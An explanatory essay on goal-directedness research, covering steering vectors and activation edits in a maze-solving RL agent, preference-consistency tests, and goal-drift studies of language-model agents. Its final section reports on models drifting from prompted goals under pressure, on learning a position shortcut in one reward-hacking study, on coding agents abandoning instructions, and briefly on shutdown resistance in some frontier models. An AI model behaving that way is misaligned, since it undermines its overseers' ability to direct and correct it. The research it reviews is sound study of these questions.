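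Each filter in the network's 15 convolutional layers produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations that record how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. The filters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every image.

Mini and colleagues focused on a point about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. They inspected these activations for mazes with cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose positive values move with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are usually about 0.6 at the cheese's position and −0.2 elsewhere. When they set every activation in this channel to zero, the agent sought cheese slightly less and otherwise behaved as before.

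It isn't surprising that the network contains this information. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar search in another maze network, using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Probes trained to detect whether there was cheese at one particular square were about 99% accurate at most points in the network, including the first layer. The image already shows the cheese, so a probe can detect it even from a layer that has barely processed the image. To find out which information affects the agent's choices, researchers have to change the activations and see what the agent does.

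### Swapping activations between mazes

If the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese, their values should be interchangeable between any two mazes with cheese in the same place, however different the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested this by running the network on a second maze, copying the values of the 11 channels into its run on the first maze, and then running the remaining layers. They checked, for 200 mazes, whether this changed the most likely action at the decision square.

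The agent's choice changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese in the second maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information that affects it, since the choice sometimes changed even when the location was the same.

We shouldn't expect the first figure to be close to 100%. The new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, the network's other channels still contain traces of the real cheese, and the agent often ignores cheese far from the corner. In the researchers' examples, the agent goes to the copied location when that location is near the top right. If they copy the values from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually heads for the top right instead, as it often does when real cheese is there.

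A control experiment in the appendix gives a weaker result. The researchers compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random, measuring the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

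As expected, replacing the cheese-tracking channels is the only replacement that has a larger effect when the cheese moves. But the difference is small. Even when the cheese stays in the same place, replacing these channels changes behaviour more than replacing random channels does. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis would predict. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions in general.

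The average may also hide important changes. In a maze with 150 open squares, completely reversing the agent's choice at only two squares would change the average by just 1.3%. The figures for the decision square avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

The researchers could also direct the agent to a place without cheese. When they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, roughly nine times its usual value at the cheese, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when there was cheese elsewhere.

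This worked best for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner. In the online discussion, one of the researchers guessed that changing about 11 activations would succeed around half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Measurements showed the same pattern. When the team edited seven of the channels at once, the geometric mean of the step probabilities was about 0.9 for targets on the route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from the route.

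Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing channel 55 alone. In 13 × 13 mazes, the geometric mean (not a success rate), averaged over all target squares, rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Placing real cheese at the target worked better still. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network, which they did not identify, also help the agent find cheese.

### Two vectors that work in only one direction

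A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations, or subtract from them, to change its behaviour. To make a cheese vector, Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at the start, once with cheese and once without:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

The vector has one number for each of the 32,768 activations. Subtracting it at the starting square gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The researchers also subtracted it at every other square, where this is not guaranteed to give those activations.

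According to their earlier post, the vector reduced the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, and made the agent more likely to head for the top right. It also worked in the other networks of the series that took detours to reach cheese. Random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the result wasn't just due to disturbing the network.

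Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, even though the probability was below 0.81 in half of the mazes and had room to rise. This counts against the team's first guess, that the vector represents a general motivation to seek cheese, because adding such a vector should have made the agent seek cheese more.

To compute the top-right vector, the researchers edited a maze to open a path to a square higher up in the top right, leaving the cheese unchanged. The vector is the activations for the edited maze minus those for the original. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses this order, but the appendix and the earlier post both use the order given here.) Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, including in some mazes where it would normally stop short. Subtracting the vector did not make it less likely to go there.

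These asymmetries surprised the researchers. Readers of their posts suggested that both vectors change what the network registers about the maze, and one researcher had a similar idea about the cheese vector. Adding evidence of cheese would then make no difference if the network already registers the cheese fully, and removing evidence of a path to a higher corner would make no difference if there is no such path.

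Networks can easily produce such limits because many of their layers replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose a later layer computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from the evidence for cheese, x, and max(0, y) from the evidence for a path to a higher corner, y. With invented values of x = 1 and y = 0, the outputs behave like the two vectors:

| Signal | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
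| Cheese, from x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path to a higher corner, from y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody has shown that the network contains this calculation, but the calculation shows that the asymmetries could come from something simpler than a motivation that can only be turned down or only turned up.

The researchers also combined the two edits. In their example, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the extreme top right. They had not expected the edits to work together so well, since training never prepared the network for either. However, both edits push the agent away from the cheese and toward the corner. A better test of whether cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are independent would strengthen the first while weakening the second, but adding the cheese vector doesn't strengthen cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right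 vector doesn't weaken corner-seeking.

### A record of the cheese or a wish to reach it

The main objection to the team's interpretation is that a channel that follows the cheese may only record where the cheese is. A hungry driver who hears that a restaurant has moved will go to the new address, but is no hungrier than before. One reader of the earlier post raised this objection about channel 55, asking why the team described it as part of the agent's motivation.

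Much of the evidence suggests that the cheese vector reflects where the network perceives the cheese to be. Subtracting the vector often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first, and a general motivation to seek cheese should not depend so precisely on location. The agent also often ignores a false cheese location far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

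The researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole calculation that draws the agent to some place, normally the location of the cheese. On this view, changing that place is one way of changing the motivation. They added that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that look unmotivated on their own.

This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help us choose between the explanations. An agent with one fixed scoring rule that values both the cheese and the corner would also need a calculation that steers it toward the cheese, and a false cheese location would redirect it too.

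The researchers also said in their reply that different cheese-tracking channels seem to make the agent more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 55 has a wider effect. If this holds up, it would support the idea that the agent has several tendencies that depend on the situation. But the evidence was preliminary, and the researchers said they did not yet understand how later layers use any of these channels.

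A similar objection applies to the top-right vector. Another reader proposed that the agent might have a single goal, roughly to maximise

x + y + 10 × (1 if it has found the cheese, otherwise 0),

where x and y are its coordinates, counted from the bottom left. Suppose the highest reachable corner is at (12, 12) and the cheese is at (7, 9). Ending at the corner scores 24 and ending at the cheese scores 7 + 9 + 10 = 26, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the top-right vector makes the network respond as if it could reach (14, 14), the corner scores 28 and the agent goes there instead. Its goal has not changed.

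This rule would also explain why the agent prefers cheese near the corner, because such cheese has higher coordinates. Cheese at (3, 9) would score only 22, less than the original corner. The reader called the rule very simplified, and it leaves out the number of steps to the cheese. Still, an edit that makes the agent go to the corner more often doesn't prove that the agent has a separate tendency to go there.

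### Directions in the last convolutional layer

In a follow-up study, another researcher examined the network's last convolutional layer, which is closer to the action output. The study compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. The sum of its activations is high when the path to the cheese leads up, and channel 73 behaves similarly for paths to the right.

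When the cheese was in the 5 × 5 training region and the total in channel 121 was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up, and the agent went up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high, the agent still went up in 95% of the sampled mazes, but this was usually the wrong way to the cheese. The channel seems to signal "go up", which leads to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

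To test whether the channel causes these mistakes, the researcher put cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and altered the channel's values. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of runs, up from 40%. The increase is far larger than chance would explain. But the agent still missed the cheese almost half the time, so other parts of the network must also contribute to the mistakes.

The study suggests that many such channels each push for an action and that the last layers add up their influence. A reader noted that this resembles shard theory. But "go up" is not a goal, and any agent that navigates mazes needs a way to represent directions. If the network uses one channel for both targets, it does not keep cheese-seeking and corner-seeking completely separate all the way to its output. Any separate tendencies would have to combine in or before this layer.

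### Where the cheese stops mattering

A later study tested more directly whether the agent's tendency to seek cheese depends on the situation. It compared the agent's behaviour with and without cheese in mazes of 15 × 15 squares with no internal walls. The cheese strongly affected the agent's moves when the agent was near it, but hardly affected them when the agent was far away.

Probes detected the presence of cheese almost perfectly in most layers, and with about 90% accuracy even in the layer that produces the action probabilities. The author had instead expected information about distant cheese to disappear in the later layers, at the point where the network stops using it. In the later layers, though, the cheese affected the activations most when the agent was next to it, and much less at about four squares' distance along the diagonal.

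So when the agent ignores distant cheese, the network has still detected it, but that information has less influence on the action. Shard theory predicts this, but so does a fixed scoring rule that discounts distant rewards. It is hard to distinguish these explanations in empty mazes, because without walls, cheese that is far away in a straight line is also many steps away. Empty mazes also differ greatly from the training mazes, so the agent may behave unusually in them.

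In the study, when the maze was empty and had no cheese, the agent clearly headed for the top right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its preferred directions looked arbitrary. Its apparent goal of reaching the corner may therefore depend partly on habits of following walls and corridors.

### What the three readings predict

The agent still tends to head toward the top right in ordinary mazes when researchers remove the cheese or subtract the cheese vector. An agent that sought only cheese and sometimes made mistakes should have no particular destination in either case, so the internal evidence counts most clearly against that explanation.

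It is harder to tell whether the network has several tendencies or one rule that values both targets. The table compares what each explanation predicts, using a rule that discounts rewards by the number of steps.

| Change to the network | Several tendencies | One discounting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the cheese | Agent goes to the corner | Agent goes to the corner | Agent heads for the top right |
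| Remove the pull of the corner | Agent still seeks nearby cheese | Agent still seeks cheese | Not achieved |
| Change only the straight-line distance to the cheese that the network represents | Choice may change | Choice stays the same | Apparently untested |

In the first test, the team weakened cheese-seeking without ruining the agent's ability to navigate to the top right, as shard theory predicts. But a single rule would produce the same result. Mini and colleagues identified no channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the top-right vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower that priority, but it did not.

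Finding separate parts of the network for the cheese and the corner would not rule out a single fixed rule, because a network with one such rule could store the value of each target in a different place. Learning what strengthens or weakens the cheese's influence on the agent would tell us more.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could first look for where in the network the agent's target is determined, by training probes at each layer to predict where the agent will go, instead of where the cheese is, and comparing the results. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports something similar for a six-layer transformer, a different type of network, in a grid world. The accuracy of probes for the hidden subgoals behind the behaviour in its data rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network.

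The next step would be to change the network's representation of the distance to the cheese while leaving the walls and the recorded location of the cheese alone. The study of empty mazes found that probes could predict the straight-line distance between agent and cheese very accurately from the layer that contains the 11 channels, and it proposed altering this information. Researchers would first need to repeat the probing in mazes with walls, where the straight-line distance can differ from the path length. An effect from changing only the straight-line distance would count against the discounting rule, and no effect would support it.

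Any such edit could also change where the network represents the cheese as being. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a map of a grid world from a language model's activations and judges the model's moves by that map instead of the real one. To check for this in the maze network, researchers could similarly decode the cheese's location after each edit. If the decoded location had moved and the agent walked efficiently toward the new one, the edit would have changed the agent's information rather than the strength of a tendency.

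*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to look for the corner goal. It studied a language model that writes code in several steps, and identified 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier in the text) that carry the model's next sub-goal, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Copying the output of these heads into the model's processing of a program in another language usually made the model carry out the same step there. In the maze network, researchers could look for a set of activations that makes the agent head for the corner when copied into mazes where it would otherwise go to the cheese.

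When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still write most of the steps. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250. The maze network seems to have backups too, because in the follow-up study the agent still went to the cheese in a test maze after the researcher set 16 important channels to zero. So even if disabling a suspected corner component had no effect, the network could still have a tendency toward the corner. Researchers would have to disable larger sets until the agent stopped heading there in mazes without cheese, and then check whether it still went to cheese nearby.

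## Whether the choices fit one fixed ranking

If an agent follows a single fixed scoring rule, its choices should be consistent in two ways that researchers can check from behaviour alone. It should not set out for the cheese and then turn back for the corner when nothing in the maze has changed. And if it usually prefers object A to object B, and B to C, it should usually prefer A to C.

### Changes of priority during a run

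Mini and colleagues weakly suspected that the maze network's priorities change as the agent moves through a maze. The network has no memory, so any such change must come from the agent's new position, not from how long it has been walking.

Data from decision squares can't settle whether the choices fit one fixed ranking. One agent might value the cheese based on its distance from the decision square, which stays the same for the whole run. Another might use the cheese's distance from wherever the agent currently stands. The two distances are equal at the decision square, so both agents make the same choice there in every maze, even though only the second changes its priorities during the run.

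To see what the policy does elsewhere, the researchers placed the agent on each open square of a maze in turn and drew its action probabilities as a map of arrows. Most of these squares don't help with this question. The mazes have no loops, so the cheese and the corner require different moves only on the direct route between them. The agent joins this route at the decision square, and the map also shows the action probabilities along the rest of it.

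At each square between the two targets, we can calculate

L = ln(P(step toward cheese) / P(step toward corner)).

Suppose the agent values only the cheese and the corner, and discounts both for delay. Each step toward the cheese also takes it one step farther from the corner, so L should rise all the way. If L falls, the agent is losing interest in the cheese as it gets closer.

This could happen in a corridor that leads away from the cheese before doubling back. The table compares two invented agents in such a corridor. One uses the earlier discounting rule with the same numbers. The other has a corner tendency of strength 2 and a cheese tendency of strength 3.8 − 0.3e, where e is the straight-line distance to the cheese. The last two columns show how likely each agent is to head for the cheese.

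| Position | Steps to cheese | Straight line to cheese | Steps to corner | Discounting rule | Two tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square | 16 | 4 | 26 | 61% | 65% |
| Six steps into the corridor | 10 | 8.2 | 32 | 96% | 34% |

Both agents will probably enter the corridor. Six steps in, the discounting agent almost always keeps going, while the agent with two tendencies usually starts to turn back.

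Researchers would need the full probabilities and many mazes to run this test on the maze network. The arrows show only the difference between opposite moves, so a 50% chance of moving right and a 40% chance of moving left looks the same as 10% and 0%. If L fell in only one maze, the agent might value some unlisted spot near the decision square, since we can always find some goal that fits. A steady rise wouldn't rule out that the agent has several tendencies, because a tendency that depends on the number of steps also gets stronger as the agent approaches. Mini and colleagues recommended the maps as evidence on this question but left it open.

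People who study animals face a similar problem, because an animal's goals can change as it gets tired or full. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) infers several reward functions from behaviour and allows the animal to switch between them. It tests this method on real mice choosing between two options. But allowing switches makes the goals harder to identify. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a reward that can change over time leaves room for ambiguity at every step, so it looks for the explanation with the fewest switches. For an agent that walks toward the corner and turns round once, that explanation might have a single switch.

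An agent can also change targets without changing its priorities. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first about 93% of the time. The agent changed targets after each key but largely kept to the same order.

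The researchers could easily change the order by altering the network's activations. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of runs. They think this works because activations normally rise as the agent collects objects, so the network responds as if the blue key were already gone. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network. The 93% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent still prefers the blue key when another object is much closer.

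### Choices between pairs of objects

Brown and Young tested consistency across many pairs of objects. They trained agents in mazes of 8 × 8 squares to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, which was either red or black. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

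For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes. The resulting 24 objects form the 276 pairs on which each agent made its 100 runs. In training without distractors, the agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their rewards didn't require consistent choices.

The researchers' standard of consistency was Boltzmann-rational choice, here with one fixed score s for each object:

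P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The formula reduces an agent's 276 pairwise preferences to 24 scores, so it can easily fail. In particular, the log odds must add up:

ln(P(A over C) / P(C over A)) = ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) + ln(P(B over C) / P(C over B)).

For example, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time has log odds of 1 for that pair. If it chooses B over C 88% of the time, the log odds are 2. The log odds for A over C should then be 3, which means choosing A 95% of the time. An agent that chose A over C only 80% of the time would still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores would reproduce its choices exactly.

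Additivity is therefore a stricter requirement than having a consistent ranking. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, can fail to recover the ranking even in some simple games that have one. Brown and Young also used Elo scores, which follow the formula above on a different scale, so a poor fit would not have proved that their agents lacked a consistent ranking.

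Each agent's choices fit one fixed ranking well. Brown and Young calculated its scores from three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

This figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It leaves out pairs where the agent's two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, because the more frequent choice means little when the rates are that close.

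The predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average. With 100 runs per pair, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about four points, or more if many runs reached neither object. Fixed scores therefore describe these agents well, but probably not perfectly.

### How earlier training shows in the scores

Brown and Young found that earlier goals persisted after later training, so the agents were not simply pursuing their latest goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to value crosses. The same pattern held across the agents trained in two stages.

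When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal, so it had less need to learn about the shape. Learning theories in psychology predict a similar effect, called blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies it.

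To explain these effects, Brown and Young model the value of an object as the sum of values for its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value toward a target and spreads the increase over its features. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

w_new = w_old + ((T − φ · w_old) / ‖φ‖²) φ.

Here w lists the values of the features, φ has a 1 for each feature of the training object and a 0 for every other feature, and T is the target value. The object's value before training is φ · w_old. Since each object has one colour and one shape, ‖φ‖² is 2, and the update adds half of T − φ · w_old to the value of each of the object's features.

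Suppose all values start at 0 and T is 1. Training on a shape with an old colour leaves a gap of 1, so both features gain 0.5. If the agent then trains on the same shape with a new colour, the shape already gives the object a value of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the shape and the new colour gain 0.25 each.

| Training | Shape | Old colour | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape with old colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
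| Shape with old colour, then with new colour | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shape with new colour only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The old colour keeps its full value because the second stage never involves it. The new colour ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. In this example, the agent slightly prefers its first goal to its latest one. The object with the old colour has a total value of 1.25 and the one with the new colour has 1, so the agent has a 56% chance of choosing the older goal.

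In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Shapes generally have more effect than colours. Crosses have the most, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, has the least. In the fitted model, training on a black cross gives 87% of the increase to the cross shape and 13% to black.

The full model uses the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents and predicts each agent's preferences from its training history alone. It correctly predicts the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases, or 79% excluding runs that reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but the model's average error was barely higher on training histories held out of the fitting.

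A version that considered only the last stage of training did much worse, which supports the finding that earlier goals persist. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. Order matters for some agents whose two goals share a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance.

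### One ranking made of several parts

These results support part of each explanation, the one with several tendencies and the one with a single unlisted goal. The agent learns to value a shape and two colours separately, at different times, and all three values continue to influence its choices. But adding these values gives each object one score, and the scores give a single ranking. An experimenter who had listed only "go to the first object" and "go to the second object" as candidate goals would have missed this combined goal.

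We can use another comparison in the study to estimate how well a sum of parts describes the agents. Brown and Young measured prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. The average error was 0.368 when treating all outcomes as equally likely, 0.092 when fitting a separate score to each object, and 0.125 when adding up scores for colour and shape. The sums therefore achieved about 88% of the separate scores' improvement, using 10 numbers per agent instead of 24.

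An agent can have separate learned parts and still make choices that fit one consistent ranking. The two explanations conflict only if the strength of the parts depends on the situation. In Brown and Young's model, a cross contributes the same value whether it is next to the agent or on the other side of the maze. Shard theory predicts that this value could differ between the two positions.

The study doesn't test this prediction. The researchers placed the agent and the objects at random and averaged the results for each pair over all positions.

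### What an average can hide

Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 90% of mazes where A is near and 30% of mazes where A is far. The score difference between A and B is then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 when A is near and ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.8 when it is far. If half of the mazes are of each kind, the agent chooses A in 60% of all runs, which looks like a steady, mild preference for A with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4.

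An agent that always takes the nearer object is a more extreme case. If the objects are placed at random, it will choose each one about half the time, so equal scores for all objects describe these averages perfectly even though its choices depend entirely on distance. It would also hardly affect the 89.73% figure, because that figure leaves out near-ties.

The same problem arises when the preferences of people rating language models' answers depend on something the researchers didn't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, in that case, fitting one score to each option ranks the options by Borda count, which is in effect the average rate at which an option beats the others. An option can therefore rank below one it usually beats. Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 60% of runs, A over C in 60%, and B over C in 90%. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B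 wins 65%, so the fitted scores put B above A.

We can model choices as Boltzmann-rational without averaging over situations in this way. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses the same formula, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, with scores that can depend on the context as well as the outcome. An agent could therefore be Boltzmann-rational when choosing among nearby objects and when choosing among distant ones, but rank objects differently in the two cases.

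Brown and Young's 100 runs per pair would be enough for a rough check of whether the order changes with distance. Researchers could split the runs by distance and fit separate scores for near and far objects. With about 50 runs in each half, the result for any one pair would be uncertain by about seven percentage points, but each agent's scores would draw on all 276 pairs.

### Comparing one goal with a combination

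MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that can help to compare such explanations. It asks how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The prediction comes from a Boltzmann-rational model of the agent, with β chosen to give the best fit. For a goal U, the measure is

the maximum over β of E[Σ (ln P_β(action) − ln(1/number of possible actions))],

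where P_β is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent took, and the sum runs over its decisions.

In their example, a mouse can move toward a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the measure is 0.19. If it always moves toward the cheese, the measure is ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Always moving away also gives 0.69, because the measure depends on how predictably the mouse moves relative to the cheese, not on which direction it moves.

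When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's choices. For the agent that chooses A in 90% of near cases and 30% of far ones, a goal that considers only which object the agent reaches gives a value of 0.02. If the goal can also depend on whether A was near, the value rises to 0.23, because averaging the agent's preference across near and far cases loses most of what we could predict about it.

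The search can also find a narrower goal than the designers intended. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal for reaching any square in a goal region of a small grid world. As they enlarged the region, the intended goal predicted the policies less well, but the best goal in the class still predicted them well. The policies always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so a goal that rewarded only those squares fit better than the intended one.

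Adding goals to a class can never lower its value, so a higher value alone doesn't show that an agent has several goals. The class has to exclude goals defined by the agent's own actions, because these would again fit any policy. A fair test is to fit both explanations to some of the mazes and see how well each predicts the rest. The mazes also have to cover the same range of situations, because two almost identical policies can get very different values if they lead the agent to different places.

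Even then, a value of 0.23 for the invented agent would not show whether its tendencies vary with distance or its values are fixed and discounted, since either could make A more attractive when it is near. A better test would place A and B at equal distances from the agent, first 3 steps away and then 12. If both values are fixed and discounted at the same rate, distance can weaken the agent's preference but can't reverse it. An agent that chose A 90% of the time at 3 steps and only 30% at 12 would therefore not fit the discounting rule.

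## Whether language-model agents show the same mixture

Language-model agents can give mixed results too, but the cause is harder to find. A language model is a network that continues a text. It becomes an agent when developers let it call tools, such as a program that buys shares, and add each tool's output to the text. That text contains all the information the agent has about its situation, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far, which the maze network lacked.

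A separating test differs for language models in two ways. First, both of the maze network's candidate goals came from training, whereas a language model can get one goal from its prompt and another, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, from training. Second, the test situation is described in text, which can have several reasonable interpretations. For example, an instruction to maximise a fund's profits may or may not apply when the fund's clients object. An agent that seems to switch goals may therefore have a single goal, such as doing what its employer wants, and interpret the same instruction differently in different contexts.

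Some experiments still closely resemble the moved-coin experiment. In the training questions of *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer was always in the same position. "Give the correct answer" and "choose that position" were therefore both candidate goals, and the models came to choose by position. Further training without this bias reversed the shift, though unevenly.

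In a grid world from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model could choose between two equally short paths to its goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The key systematically influenced the model's behaviour. But because the paths were equally short, this doesn't show that the model would have given up any progress toward its goal to get a key.

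### Profit against emissions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions (the system prompt) told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails arguing for the competing goal, but none ordered it to adopt that goal.

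The researchers measured goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal in its prompt. They took the share of the budget that an agent invested in suitable stocks when nobody argued against its goal, and subtracted the share it invested in those stocks under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. When the prompt called it the agent's only goal and said to ignore the other one, drift fell sharply for every model.

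This suggests that much of the mixture came from an ambiguous prompt. Stakeholders have some say in what a fund is for, so an agent whose goal was to serve the fund could reasonably respond to their emails. The difference between the two goals is also hard to interpret because, as Arike and colleagues point out, it could reflect the models' own preferences or small differences between the messages on each side.

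In a harder version, the agent had to build up profits first and then return to minimising emissions. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only low-emission stocks, so its purchases alone would have suggested that it was consistently following the emissions goal. But the longer the first phase had lasted, the more of its old high-emission stocks it kept, although the prompt told it to sell them.

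To find out why longer first phases increased drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, which caused little drift in most cases. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which the researchers take as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, this test can't show a change of goal, because an agent that copies random strings stops using its trading tools, and the score counts that as complete drift.

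In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, these models barely drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. All the models continued the same run, so the result may depend on its details. In a second environment, where agents had to order the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered much better.

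Another of their tests produced almost no mixed results. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions and let it continue for 10 more. In nearly every run, the model followed one goal perfectly. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stayed with profit, whereas the GPT and Gemini models switched. The average over all models would look like a mixture, but mostly because the models differed from one another. Earlier goals also persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents, but training had changed those agents' networks, while in this test the networks stayed the same and the old goal remained only in the text.

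Even the score for a single run can mislead. Menon and colleagues calculate drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget.

An agent that puts three quarters of its budget into suitable stocks and the rest into unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that puts half into suitable stocks and keeps the rest in cash gets the same score, although it has done nothing for the competing goal.

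Menon and colleagues noticed that agents often wrote messages in line with their assigned goal but still had a drift score above zero. They suspected that the prompt was unclear about whether "the entire budget" included stocks the agent already held. After they clarified this, GPT-5 mini consistently kept to its goal, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. Clearer instructions can also remove apparent self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found this for one model that had resisted being shut down, but *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that the effect of wording varies between models.

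### Instructions against trained values

In the trading experiments, both goals appeared in the text. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) instead tested an instruction that conflicted with values the models had probably acquired in training. Three coding agents each worked through 12 programming tasks in random order, with ten runs per condition. They had a file of instructions to favour one value over another, for example by passing on user records without removing names. In some conditions, the code included comments with arguments against the instruction.

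The agents were much more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported it. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favour efficiency and the comments supported security, its violations rose until it broke the instruction in all ten runs at the ninth task. When it was instructed to favour security and the comments supported efficiency, it drifted little. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because comments could lead it to give up privacy for more useful data.

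On the first reading, these models have a trained tendency toward security that the comments strengthen. But a single unlisted goal, such as "do what the organisation would want", could produce the same behaviour. According to some comments, auditors or lawyers had forbidden the practice, which is relevant to an agent with that goal. The comments also used different arguments in each direction, so the asymmetry may partly depend on which arguments were more persuasive. A better test would include comments that praise security but give no new information about what the organisation wants.

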